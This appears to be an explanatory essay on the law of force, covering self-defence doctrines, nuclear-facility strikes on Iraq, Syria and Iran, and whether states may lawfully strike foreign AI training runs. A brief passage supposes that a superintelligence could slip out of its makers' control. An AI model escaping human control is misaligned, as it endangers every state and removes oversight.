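# Pre-emptive Force Against Dangerous Technology and the Ban on the Use of Force

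## The ban on force, its two exceptions, and why AI training has raised the question

The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs when one state may use military force against another. Its main text is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, which now binds nearly every state. The Charter bans force between states, with two accepted exceptions: self-defence and action authorised by the UN Security Council. For decades governments and scholars have debated whether a state may also destroy a dangerous technology in another country before anyone has used it. The early cases concerned nuclear facilities. Since 2023 the debate has also covered artificial intelligence (AI), in particular the very large computations used to train new models.

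### What the Charter forbids and what it leaves open

Article 2(4) obliges UN members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the UN. Without the closing phrase, a state could argue that a quick raid that takes no territory and topples no government falls outside the ban. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, read the article as banning all force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. They add that a threat is unlawful whenever carrying it out would be, which is relevant to any policy of deterrence. Only states can breach the article, but sabotage by an intelligence agency counts as an act of its state.

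Force here means armed force, and most lawyers agree that economic or political pressure alone does not count. Cyber operations are harder to classify. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, treats a hack that makes aircraft crash as plainly a use of force. He reports that a growing number of states also include hacks that break nothing physical, if their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Buchan agrees, because states now depend so heavily on working networks and data. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg also judge operations by their scale and effects. In their example, an operation that knocks out the computers controlling a state's nuclear weapons for a few seconds might fall below the threshold, while a longer outage would probably cross it.

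Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, the International Court of Justice limited that term to the gravest forms of force, in a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States over its support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court held that giving rebels weapons may be a use of force without being an armed attack. A state that suffers only a lesser use of force may respond with countermeasures, but not with force of its own. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, a view that Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg report and reject.

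Even after an armed attack, a state's use of force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. The state must report it to the Security Council at once, and the right to self-defence lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A third state may join in only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help.

The Security Council has wider powers. Under Article 39 it determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures (Article 40), order steps short of force such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41) and, if it considers those inadequate, take or authorise military action (Article 42). Article 39 does not require an armed attack, or even the prospect of one, so the Council can lawfully act against a danger much earlier than a single state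 can. But such a decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto military action against itself.

### Force before an attack

The words "if an armed attack occurs" leave it unclear how long a threatened state has to wait before using force. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun, as when an enemy has announced a missile strike and is fuelling the missiles. Preventive force is force against a danger that may arise later, with no attack imminent. The United States seriously considered using preventive force to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks,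 Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Writers apply the word "pre-emptive" to both kinds of force, and in its broad sense it covers any action taken before the feared harm.

The Court's 1986 judgment expressly declined to give a view on the question of an imminent attack, which neither side had raised. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, an Oxford thesis on how the law of force can change, observes that as more states claimed a broader right of pre-emptive or preventive self-defence, other UN members felt compelled to object openly.

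### How a further exception could arise

International law has no legislature that could add a third exception. States would have to amend the Charter, agree to read it differently or build up a new custom, and the ban's special legal rank is an obstacle to each.

Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two thirds of UN members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means at least 129 ratifications. States have amended the Charter only to change the size and voting rules of UN bodies, and have never amended the articles on force.

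States can reinterpret a treaty without a formal vote. Under the general law of treaties, the parties' later agreements, or their practice in applying the treaty, can establish what they take it to mean. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) collects the rules. Silence may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. But the parties are presumed to be interpreting their treaty, not amending it, and states have not generally recognised a power to amend by practice alone. Johnston argues that a new exception to Article 2(4) would depart so far from the ordinary meaning of the text that every UN member would have to agree to it, which would let a single objector block it.

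Customary international law arises from a general practice that states accept as law. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, say that the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Acceptance as law (*opinio juris*) means that states act from a sense of legal right or obligation and not merely from habit. The reasons a government gives for its conduct therefore carry great weight. In 1986 the International Court of Justice explained that a state which breaks a rule, but defends itself by pleading an exception already inside the rule, confirms the rule. Discussing non-intervention, the rule against coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself, the Court said that practice pushes towards change only when a state claims "a novel right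 or an unprecedented exception" and other states share the claim in principle. It found that the United States had claimed no such right and had pleaded only collective self-defence.

The ban on force is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule from which no state may depart, by treaty or otherwise, and which only a later rule of the same rank can change. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) require acceptance by "a very large and representative majority of States" before a rule has this status. Even *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, an article that casts doubt on the ban's peremptory status, acknowledges that an overwhelming majority of scholars accept it.

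The rank makes every route harder:

- A treaty in which some states permit one another to use force contrary to the norm is void. Article 103 would in any case give the Charter priority over it.
- An amendment that scraped through with two thirds would be void as well, Johnston argues, unless a much larger majority accepted the change. She doubts that anyone would treat it as void in practice if only a handful of states dissented.
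- Silence becomes weaker evidence for a new reading of the Charter. When the United Kingdom defended its 2018 air strikes on Syria as humanitarian intervention, some states condemned the strikes and many kept quiet. Johnston does not count the quiet ones as agreeing, since a large group of states had already rejected any such right in 2000.
- A conflicting custom cannot come into existence unless the peremptory norm changes before it or along with it. Until then, the first states to act on the hoped-for exception are simply breaking the law.

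From the 1960s, many states campaigned for the law to allow force in support of peoples fighting colonial rule, but in Johnston's account they never reached the very large majority that a peremptory norm requires. A 1965 General Assembly resolution recognised the "legitimacy of the struggle" and invited states to give material help. It passed by 74 votes to 6, with 27 abstentions, but some states that voted for it had doubts about the paragraph containing this language. A 1982 resolution passed by 120 votes to 17.

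Lawyers disagree about how much of the ban has peremptory rank. The Commission's list of peremptory norms mentions only "the prohibition of aggression", which may not cover every use of force. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, a small strike on one building might fall outside the peremptory rule, and custom could in principle shift to permit it. But new custom does not amend a treaty, so Article 2(4) would still forbid the strike. Johnston concludes that the need for unanimity among UN members is a bigger obstacle than peremptory rank. Her conclusion looks sound, but it assumes that a new exception would contradict the treaty's text. Someone who thought that "territorial integrity" never covered brief, limited strikes would treat the same change as ordinary interpretation and require less agreement for it.

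States can change the details of the right of self-defence more easily than they can create a new exception. Article 51 preserves the right but custom supplies its details, so on Johnston's analysis states could adjust the conditions of necessity and proportionality, or extend the right to attacks by armed groups, through custom alone. Dropping the requirement of an armed attack would face all the same obstacles as a new exception. A government that wants to strike early therefore has good reason to describe its target as an armed attack in the making rather than ask openly for a new exception.

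### What a training run is and why it worries other states

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers start with a vast set of numbers, called weights, and run data through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Training the largest models can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them closely together in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Few companies can pay for such a site, and few countries host one. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade.

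All this makes a training run an exposed target while it lasts. Once it ends, the model is harder to destroy because the owner can copy the finished weights to other machines. Developers can also spread a run over several sites if they accept somewhat slower training, so rivals cannot count on runs staying as concentrated as they are now.

Other states have two reasons to worry, and both concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first is that its makers might lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state hurrying to get ahead could do this by accident and endanger every state, including itself. The second is that the makers might keep control and gain overwhelming power. A state with the only superintelligence could speed up all its weapons research, find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build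 a missile defence that leaves them unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its position to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The danger in this case depends on what the government would do with its advantage. For the purposes of the legal argument, a training run is "unsafe" when another state believes, rightly or wrongly, that it could lead to either result.

As of late 2026, the best public AI models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though none is superintelligent. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

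The use of force entered the debate over AI training in 2023, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments enforcing a worldwide halt to large training runs should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A draft treaty on superintelligence would limit training by its members and provide for action against violators.

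A lawyer can ask three separate questions about a strike of this kind: whether present law permits it, whether the law ought to permit it, and whether a state that acted unlawfully might still have an excuse. Someone may hold that the law forbids the strike and want the law changed, or may approve of one particular strike and still oppose a rule that would permit others. International law recognises necessity as an excuse when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission does not allow this plea for the breach of a peremptory norm, so the plea has most room to apply where a state disables a training run without using force.

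## How early a state may act in self-defence

Lawyers who discuss the use of force before an attack nearly always start with the 1837 raid on the Caroline, an American steamer. The dispute over the raid produced a narrow test, and most later debate is about whether to keep or loosen it.

### The Caroline incident

In 1837 Britain was fighting a rebellion in its Canadian colonies. Rebels, most of them American citizens, held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and a privately owned American steamer, the *Caroline*, brought them men and munitions. On 29 December British-Canadian forces crossed to the American side, set fire to the steamer at its dock and sent it over Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

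Britain pleaded "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation". The quarrel had cooled by 1840, when New York arrested a British-Canadian for taking part in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, then wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment ...", and that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Britain would therefore have to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not wait for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Webster did not believe it could show such a necessity. Green's *Docking the Caroline* recounts that the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's principles in 1842 but insisted that the facts met them.

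Later lawyers drew three conditions from these words. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, matches necessity to "leaving no choice of means", proportionality to "nothing unreasonable or excessive", and imminence to "no moment for deliberation".

Webster's formula had little effect at first, because war was lawful in the nineteenth century and a state seldom needed a legal excuse for a smaller use of force. In *Banning War*, Forcese calls self-defence a "minor sideshow" of that era. The formula began to matter once states outlawed force. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings credited the *Caroline* case with turning self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine, and after the Second World War the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited the formula.

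The *Caroline* formula has less legal authority than its fame suggests. Two governments cannot make law for all the others by exchanging letters, and states continued to ignore the formula. When Italy bombed and occupied Corfu in 1923 over the murder of an Italian, for example, the diplomats who handled the dispute held the occupation lawful without considering proportionality. The International Law Commission has since classed the raid on the *Caroline* as a case of necessity rather than self-defence. The raid may not have been anticipatory either, because the ship was already supplying the rebels. Green concludes that the formula is not itself customary law today but remains a useful guide to what the custom requires.

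### Three schools

The prominent twentieth-century scholars Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup held that a state may not use force in self-defence until an armed attack occurs. Article 51 of the UN Charter, read literally, sets the same rule. Henkin added that an actual attack is "clear, unambiguous, subject to proof, and not easily open to misinterpretation or fabrication", which is not true of a forecast. A state that has to wait also has more reason to take its fears to the Security Council. If every state may strike first, each has to worry that others will, a danger that Deeks (2015) describes in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* as states pre-empting one another's pre-emption.

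This school has most difficulty with an attack that is already on its way. Brownlie conceded that if a state had announced an attack and its fleet was approaching, the victim might intercept the fleet on the high seas. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein built a doctrine of "interceptive" self-defence on the same idea. Under this doctrine, the victim may respond once the enemy has committed itself to an attack in an apparently irrevocable way. This keeps the text of Article 51 intact by treating the attack as starting at the moment of commitment. That moment can be hard to identify, however, because a state may commit itself through a cabinet decision, which, unlike a fleet at sea, is usually not visible to others.

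A larger group of scholars, including Derek Bowett, Rosalyn Higgins and Christopher Greenwood, accepts self-defence against an imminent attack. They argue that the word "inherent" in Article 51 preserved the right as it stood before 1945, including the *Caroline* formula. They also think it unrealistic to expect a government to wait for an attack it could prevent. Their best argument for not allowing force any earlier comes from Matthew Waxman, an American scholar. If a state must wait until a specific attack is about to happen, it is more likely to have tried everything else, and the enemy is more likely to have revealed its real intentions. The usual example of self-defence against an imminent attack is Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. The strike drew little criticism from UN bodies.

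Several expert bodies have taken this middle position:

- The High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which the UN Secretary-General had set up, wrote in 2004 that a threatened state may take military action if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the action is proportionate. Anyone with a case for acting earlier should take it to the Security Council.
- The Secretary-General agreed in 2005 that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats.
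- The Institute of International Law, a learned society, recognised in 2007 a right of self-defence against a "manifestly imminent armed attack".
- The International Law Association was more guarded in 2018. It called the matter unsettled, but saw reason to accept such a right where "objectively verifiable indicators" point to a specific attack.

None of these bodies can make law, and governments are more divided than the experts. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia openly assert the right. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) also lists Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey among its recent supporters. Yet the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 120 states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". O'Meara finds state practice inconclusive.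 The International Court of Justice avoided the question in 1986 and again in 2005.

The third school would allow force against a grave danger that is still some way off. Its best-known official statement is the US National Security Strategy of 2002, written a year after the attacks of 11 September. In it, the United States reserved the right to act first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The reasoning was that an enemy with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons could strike with little or no notice, leaving a government little chance to protect its people. Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, proposed four considerations to constrain such decisions, none of which concerns when the attack will come: the size of the threat, the probability of the attack, whether peaceful alternatives have run out, and whether the action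 fits the purposes of the Charter.

Greenwood would treat an attack with weapons of mass destruction as imminent earlier than a conventional one, but only with evidence that the enemy already has the weapons and intends to use them.

The problem with Sofaer's considerations is that the magnitude of a threat can outweigh its low probability. If a government simply multiplies the two, a one per cent chance of a million deaths counts as much as the certainty of ten thousand, and almost any hostile weapons programme will justify pre-emptive force. Deeks points to a related difficulty, which is that waiting too long does the most harm with the weapons whose use is hardest to predict.

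Governments have mostly rejected this school. O'Meara finds almost no state practice supporting it, apart from that of the United States and Israel. In 2016 even the United States appeared to return to requiring an imminent attack. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo, the International Court held that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits the article sets.

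### The last window of opportunity

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed in 2003 to keep the requirement of imminence but to stop defining it by how soon the attack will come. In his view, a state may strike at its last chance to defend itself effectively against an attack that is almost certain to come. He restates the test as three requirements in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The enemy must be capable of attacking, and it must intend to attack and have irrevocably committed itself to doing so. The defender must also have reached its last opportunity to act, with no peaceful alternative likely to work. If any of the three is missing, the strike is preventive, and it is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

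The Bethlehem principles put a similar idea into a form that governments could use. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles in 2012 on self-defence against armed groups, after detailed discussions with officials from several states. Principle 8 deals with imminence. It tells a government to look at all the relevant circumstances, and names five:

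1. The nature and immediacy of the threat. Time still counts, but only as one consideration.
2. The probability of an attack.
3. Whether the attack would belong to a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity, so that a group's past attacks bear on how its next one should be judged.
4. The likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted to prevent it.
5. The likelihood of a later opportunity to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. This is the last window again.

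The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia adopted Principle 8 in official speeches in 2016 and 2017. But Bethlehem gave its five considerations no weights, so it is unclear whether a very large potential harm makes up for a low probability. He also wrote the principle for attacks by armed groups, and the three governments have not made clear whether they would apply it to another state. Akande and Liefländer (2013) find in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* that the exact content of all three concepts is somewhat unclear.

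How much turns on the choice of reading is easiest to see with dates. Suppose that state B is hostile to state A, and that A knows the following:

- Day 0: B threatens A and starts to build its first nuclear missile.
- Day 100: B's leaders order their forces to fire it at A's capital on day 300.
- Day 200: B moves the work into a bunker that A's bombs cannot reach.
- Day 260: B completes the missile.
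- Day 300: B launches.

| Reading of the law | When A may strike |
|---|---|
| Only after an attack begins | Day 300 |
| Attack imminent in time | Day 299 or 300, as B prepares to launch |
| Last window, and B must already have the weapon | Never in time: the window closes on day 199 and the missile exists only from day 260 |
| Last window, and B need only be close to having the weapon | Day 199, if nothing short of force would work |
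| Grave danger, with no need for imminence | Possibly soon after day 0, if A has tried peaceful means |

The looser version of the last-window test allows A to strike 101 days before the launch and 61 days before there is a missile to launch. It also rules out a strike on day 150, when A still has seven weeks for diplomacy.

The two middle rows differ only over capability, and Schmitt has taken both positions. Writing in 2022 about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he listed the capability to mount an attack as essential. In 2025, discussing Israel's strikes on Iran, he thought it reasonable to accept the likely acquisition of a nuclear weapon in the near term in place of existing capability, particularly if the weapon's owner could soon put it out of reach. In *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), Kevin Jon Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week,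 a month or a year, and whether a weakly armed state would gain the right to strike sooner than a strong one. In the example it would, because if A had bombs that could reach the bunker, its window would stay open well past day 199.

The requirement of intent is just as open to interpretation. Without the order of day 100, A would have only B's threats to go on. Schmitt would let A infer a commitment from repeated threats combined with progress towards the weapon, because whoever makes threats should bear the risk of being believed. Under the stricter standard proposed in an article on the German site Völkerrechtsblog, A would have to prove that B's leaders had irrevocably decided to use the weapon once they had it, so A could not strike on day 199. Schmitt thought that lawyers could plausibly argue the Israeli case either way, though the argument for legality needed a "somewhat liberal"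 reading of each requirement.

The last-window test has little support as a statement of present law. On Opinio Juris, Heller counts at most four states in favour (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and probably Israel) and the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement against. The second figure slightly oversimplifies the members' positions. The Movement's declarations condemn pre-emptive attack in general and do not mention this test, and two members, India and Iran, have claimed a right to act against imminent attacks. But those claims show only that some members accept imminence in the ordinary sense. Four states are far too few to create customary law unless the rest have acquiesced.

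Supporters of the looser approach can point to Webster's wording, which required the *necessity*, not the attack, to be instant and overwhelming. O'Meara concludes that for governments that take this approach, "imminent" has become another word for "necessary". On their view, a state may act when force is the only reasonable way left to stop a particular attack that it has positively identified, but not against a latent threat, however grave.

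Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, reads the same words differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), he says Webster set three conditions: an armed attack or something tantamount to one, whether threatened or already committed; alternatives that have failed or are impracticable; and competent intelligence that force is needed now to protect national security interests. He would count a weapons programme towards the first condition if it could threaten a state's existence and its owner has "both the intent and the capability" to use the weapons. In his view, the case for acting becomes urgent when the owner is about to reach "strategic immunity", the point at which the consequences of attacking it would be too severe. Oakley accepts that this is the logic of preventive self-defence. His third condition is hard to reconcile with the 2005 judgment,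 in which the court refused to extend Article 51 to the protection of security interests. Without O'Meara's requirement of an identified attack, the necessity test comes close to the 2002 strategy.

### When a state's survival is at stake

Schmitt and others argue that a state should have more leeway when its existence is threatened, citing paragraph 97 of the International Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and it was adopted on the President's casting vote.

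The passage supports early action less than is often assumed. The Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, and it left even that undecided. It did not say that the entitlement begins sooner when the danger is greater. Reaching that conclusion requires arguing that a state's survival overrides the ordinary limits of the law altogether, as an old doctrine holds.

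Before 1945 many jurists recognised a right of self-preservation, which did not depend on an actual or imminent attack. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss writer, taught that a state's first duty was to survive, and later governments invoked this idea to justify preventive strikes, intervention in a neighbour's internal affairs and the suppression of unrest that might spread across a border. In 1807 Britain attacked the Danish fleet and bombarded Copenhagen because it feared that Napoleon would launch an attack from Denmark, and called this necessary for the nation's preservation. Webster's formula at first strictly defined one case within this loose doctrine but, on Forcese's account, it became the model of self-defence, and no broader right remained. The Charter then gave the Security Council the task of dealing with threats to the peace.

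The Israeli lawyers Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggest that the old right of self-preservation may be coming back. They wrote *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. International lawyers broadly agreed that the attack was illegal, but many governments reacted mildly or approved. Cohen and Shany offer two explanations. Governments may have thought the attack illegal but legitimate, as many did of NATO's war over Kosovo. Or they may be returning to the idea that the law cannot stop a state from saving itself when the Security Council fails to act. On this second account, traces of the old right survive in paragraph 97, in American practice after 2001 and perhaps in the word "inherent" in Article 51.

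Cohen and Shany call a revived right of self-preservation highly problematic, because any state could invoke it and the potential for abuse is obvious. They would rather see institutions deal with threats before these become existential. Their evidence for a revival is also indirect. They acknowledge that states have relied on self-preservation only implicitly, and both attackers defended the 2026 operation as self-defence. As the International Court explained in 1986, a government that pleads an existing exception does not create a new one. The mild reaction from allies may reflect dislike of Iran, or fear of offending Washington, more than any view of the law.

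## Strikes on nuclear facilities and whether they created an exception

Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States has twice attacked Iran alongside it. These attacks are the closest examples of states using force against a dangerous technology, because each was meant at least partly to keep another state from getting a weapon it did not yet have. If a customary rule permitting such force is forming, these cases should show evidence of it. The legal grounds the attackers gave and the responses of other governments matter most.

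### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and damaged it heavily before Iraq had loaded the nuclear fuel. Iraq belonged to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. It had also accepted safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel, which had not joined the treaty, claimed self-defence. It argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs for use against Israel, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was in effect arguing that this was its last window of opportunity, an idea Schmitt developed into a test about twenty years later.

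On 19 June the UN Security Council strongly condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that the IAEA had found the safeguards in Iraq satisfactory, and it called the attack a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to place its own facilities under safeguards. It imposed no sanctions. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's closest ally (UN Security Council voting record, 1981).

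The Council did not explain which element of self-defence was missing. Its condemnation is therefore consistent both with the view that an attack must have begun and with the view that an imminent attack is enough. It is much harder to reconcile with the view that a state may destroy a reactor because the reactor might one day supply a bomb. A single resolution does not make law, but no later case drew a response as clear or as united.

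The raid did not end Iraq's interest in the bomb. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians still dispute whether the raid delayed Iraq's work on a bomb by years or led Iraq to pursue it in secret and faster.

### Al Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria that Israel believed to be a nuclear reactor. Syria had never reported it to the IAEA. There was little public outcry. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law in Amsterdam, says this was because Israel kept quiet about the operation and Syria did not want to discuss a facility it had hidden.

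Israel offered no legal justification at the time for its 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. They may also have cared less about a secret reactor than about one under inspection, like the Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981. Their quieter reaction in 2007 therefore doesn't show that opinion had shifted.

Gill lists the strike on Al Kibar as a possible case of force that was excusable though not lawful, together with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. He argues that in all three cases a negotiated settlement had almost no chance, and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required. He would tolerate unlawful force only under those conditions.

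### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran had built up its stock of enriched uranium since 2019, after the United States left a 2015 agreement that limited the stock. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent; a bomb needs about 90 per cent. American intelligence reports from earlier that year judged that Iran could enrich this material to weapons grade within days but would need at least a year to fit it into a missile warhead, and that its leaders had not decided to build one. The United States and Iran had been negotiating since April. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

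Israel attacked the next day. A first wave of about 200 aircraft, together with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran, struck nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. On 22 June American bombers dropped bunker-buster bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, while submarines fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

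Israel and the United States both claimed self-defence. Israel told the Security Council that this was the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". It also said the attack was part of an armed conflict already under way, citing Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel. The United States claimed to be defending Israel and, in its letter to the Council, added that it had advanced vital interests "in eliminating Iran’s nuclear programme". That comes close to claiming a right to stop proliferation by force, but the United States still relied on Article 51 in the letter.

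Most of the governments that spoke about the law condemned Israel's attack. *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a Völkerrechtsblog petition by international lawyers, collects the statements from the first few days. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement denounced the attack "in the strongest terms". The 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation called it a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia, also found it unlawful. (The groups' memberships overlap, so the totals cannot be added up.) When the Council met after the American strikes, only Israel clearly supported them.

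European governments responded far more mildly. President Macron of France acknowledged that the American strikes had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy in neutralizing Iran’s nuclear structures". France, Germany and the United Kingdom jointly stressed that Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), contrasted this response with the European Union's quick condemnation of Russia in 2022 for attacks on nuclear power infrastructure in Ukraine.

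### Whether the 2025 strikes were self-defence

Within hours of Israel's attack, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic called it "almost certainly illegal" (Middle East Eye, 2025). He saw no sign of an imminent Iranian attack, and he noted that most international lawyers reject force against more distant threats. Schmitt thought Israel's attack might be lawful, but only if a weapon Iran might soon acquire were treated as one it already had.

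Their disagreement was partly about facts. Israel reportedly had intelligence that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of the talks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, acknowledged on 17 June that his agency had no proof of "a systematic effort" to build one. Even if the intelligence was right, Iran would have been preparing to make a weapon, not yet to fire one, so anyone who thinks self-defence requires an imminent attack would still side with Milanovic.

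Cohen and Shany, the Israeli lawyers who later wrote about self-preservation, tried a different route in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They agreed with Milanovic that a preventive strike would be unlawful. In their view, however, Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not have to justify each new operation as a fresh act of self-defence. They gave three reasons:

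- Armed groups that Iran supports, among them Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, had been attacking Israel since October 2023.
- Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 1, 2024, and Israel had struck back inside Iran each time.
- Iranian leaders kept threatening further attacks, one general promising a strike "at the right time".

Cohen and Shany accept that an operation within a war must still be necessary and proportionate. But they think a state that is already defending itself has more freedom than a state at peace to act before an expected escalation, because no army has to wait for its enemy to choose when to escalate.

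Milanovic objected that Israeli leaders themselves had said they were acting to stop a future nuclear attack, so he saw no reason to recast the strikes as a response to a present one. He also could not see how an occasional Hezbollah or Houthi missile made it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities and kill its military leadership. Cohen and Shany replied that Israel had spoken for twenty months of a war on seven fronts, including Iran, and that a defender may take account of a sharp rise in danger during a war. Israel and Iran had stopped exchanging fire directly in October 2024, more than seven months before the strikes, and Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* warns that accepting such long pauses blurs the line between self-defence and preventive war. Zipperstein and Tucker, in the law journal *JUSTICE*, defend the strikes both as a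 response to attacks that began in April 2024 and as anticipatory self-defence against an imminent one.

The ongoing-war argument is probably the best one Israel had, because it rests on actual attacks. For the same reason, it gives little support to a general right to stop dangerous technology by force. If the argument succeeds, Israel could lawfully bomb Natanz because Iran had fired missiles at Israel, but a state that had attacked nobody still could not lawfully be bombed for enriching uranium.

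Gill asks whether the law now recognises a general right to what he calls "forcible counterproliferation", and he thinks it does not. Even the United States regarded the Osirak raid as unlawful, and Israel did not claim such a right there or at Al Kibar. States have not accepted one since, and he thinks it very unlikely that they will. He might excuse the Al Kibar strike, but not the 2025 strikes on Iran, because negotiations were still going on and the attackers went well beyond the nuclear programme when they killed commanders and scientists and demanded "unconditional surrender".

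### The war on Iran from 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting died down in April, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire in June that soon collapsed. By early December the war was in its tenth month, with a naval blockade, drone warfare and stalled talks, according to the Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). President Trump has long said the purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but a war that began by killing the head of state is a poor model for a narrow exception that would cover a raid on one facility.

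American officials gave different legal justifications for the strikes. The US ambassador told the Security Council that Iran's 47 years of hostility and support for terrorism amounted to a series of armed attacks. Trump said Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had struck alone, then retracted this. The White House's report to Congress did not mention an imminent attack. Israel said it was acting within its existing war with Iran, and its prime minister claimed that Iran was renewing its nuclear and missile programmes at sites Israel could not hit.

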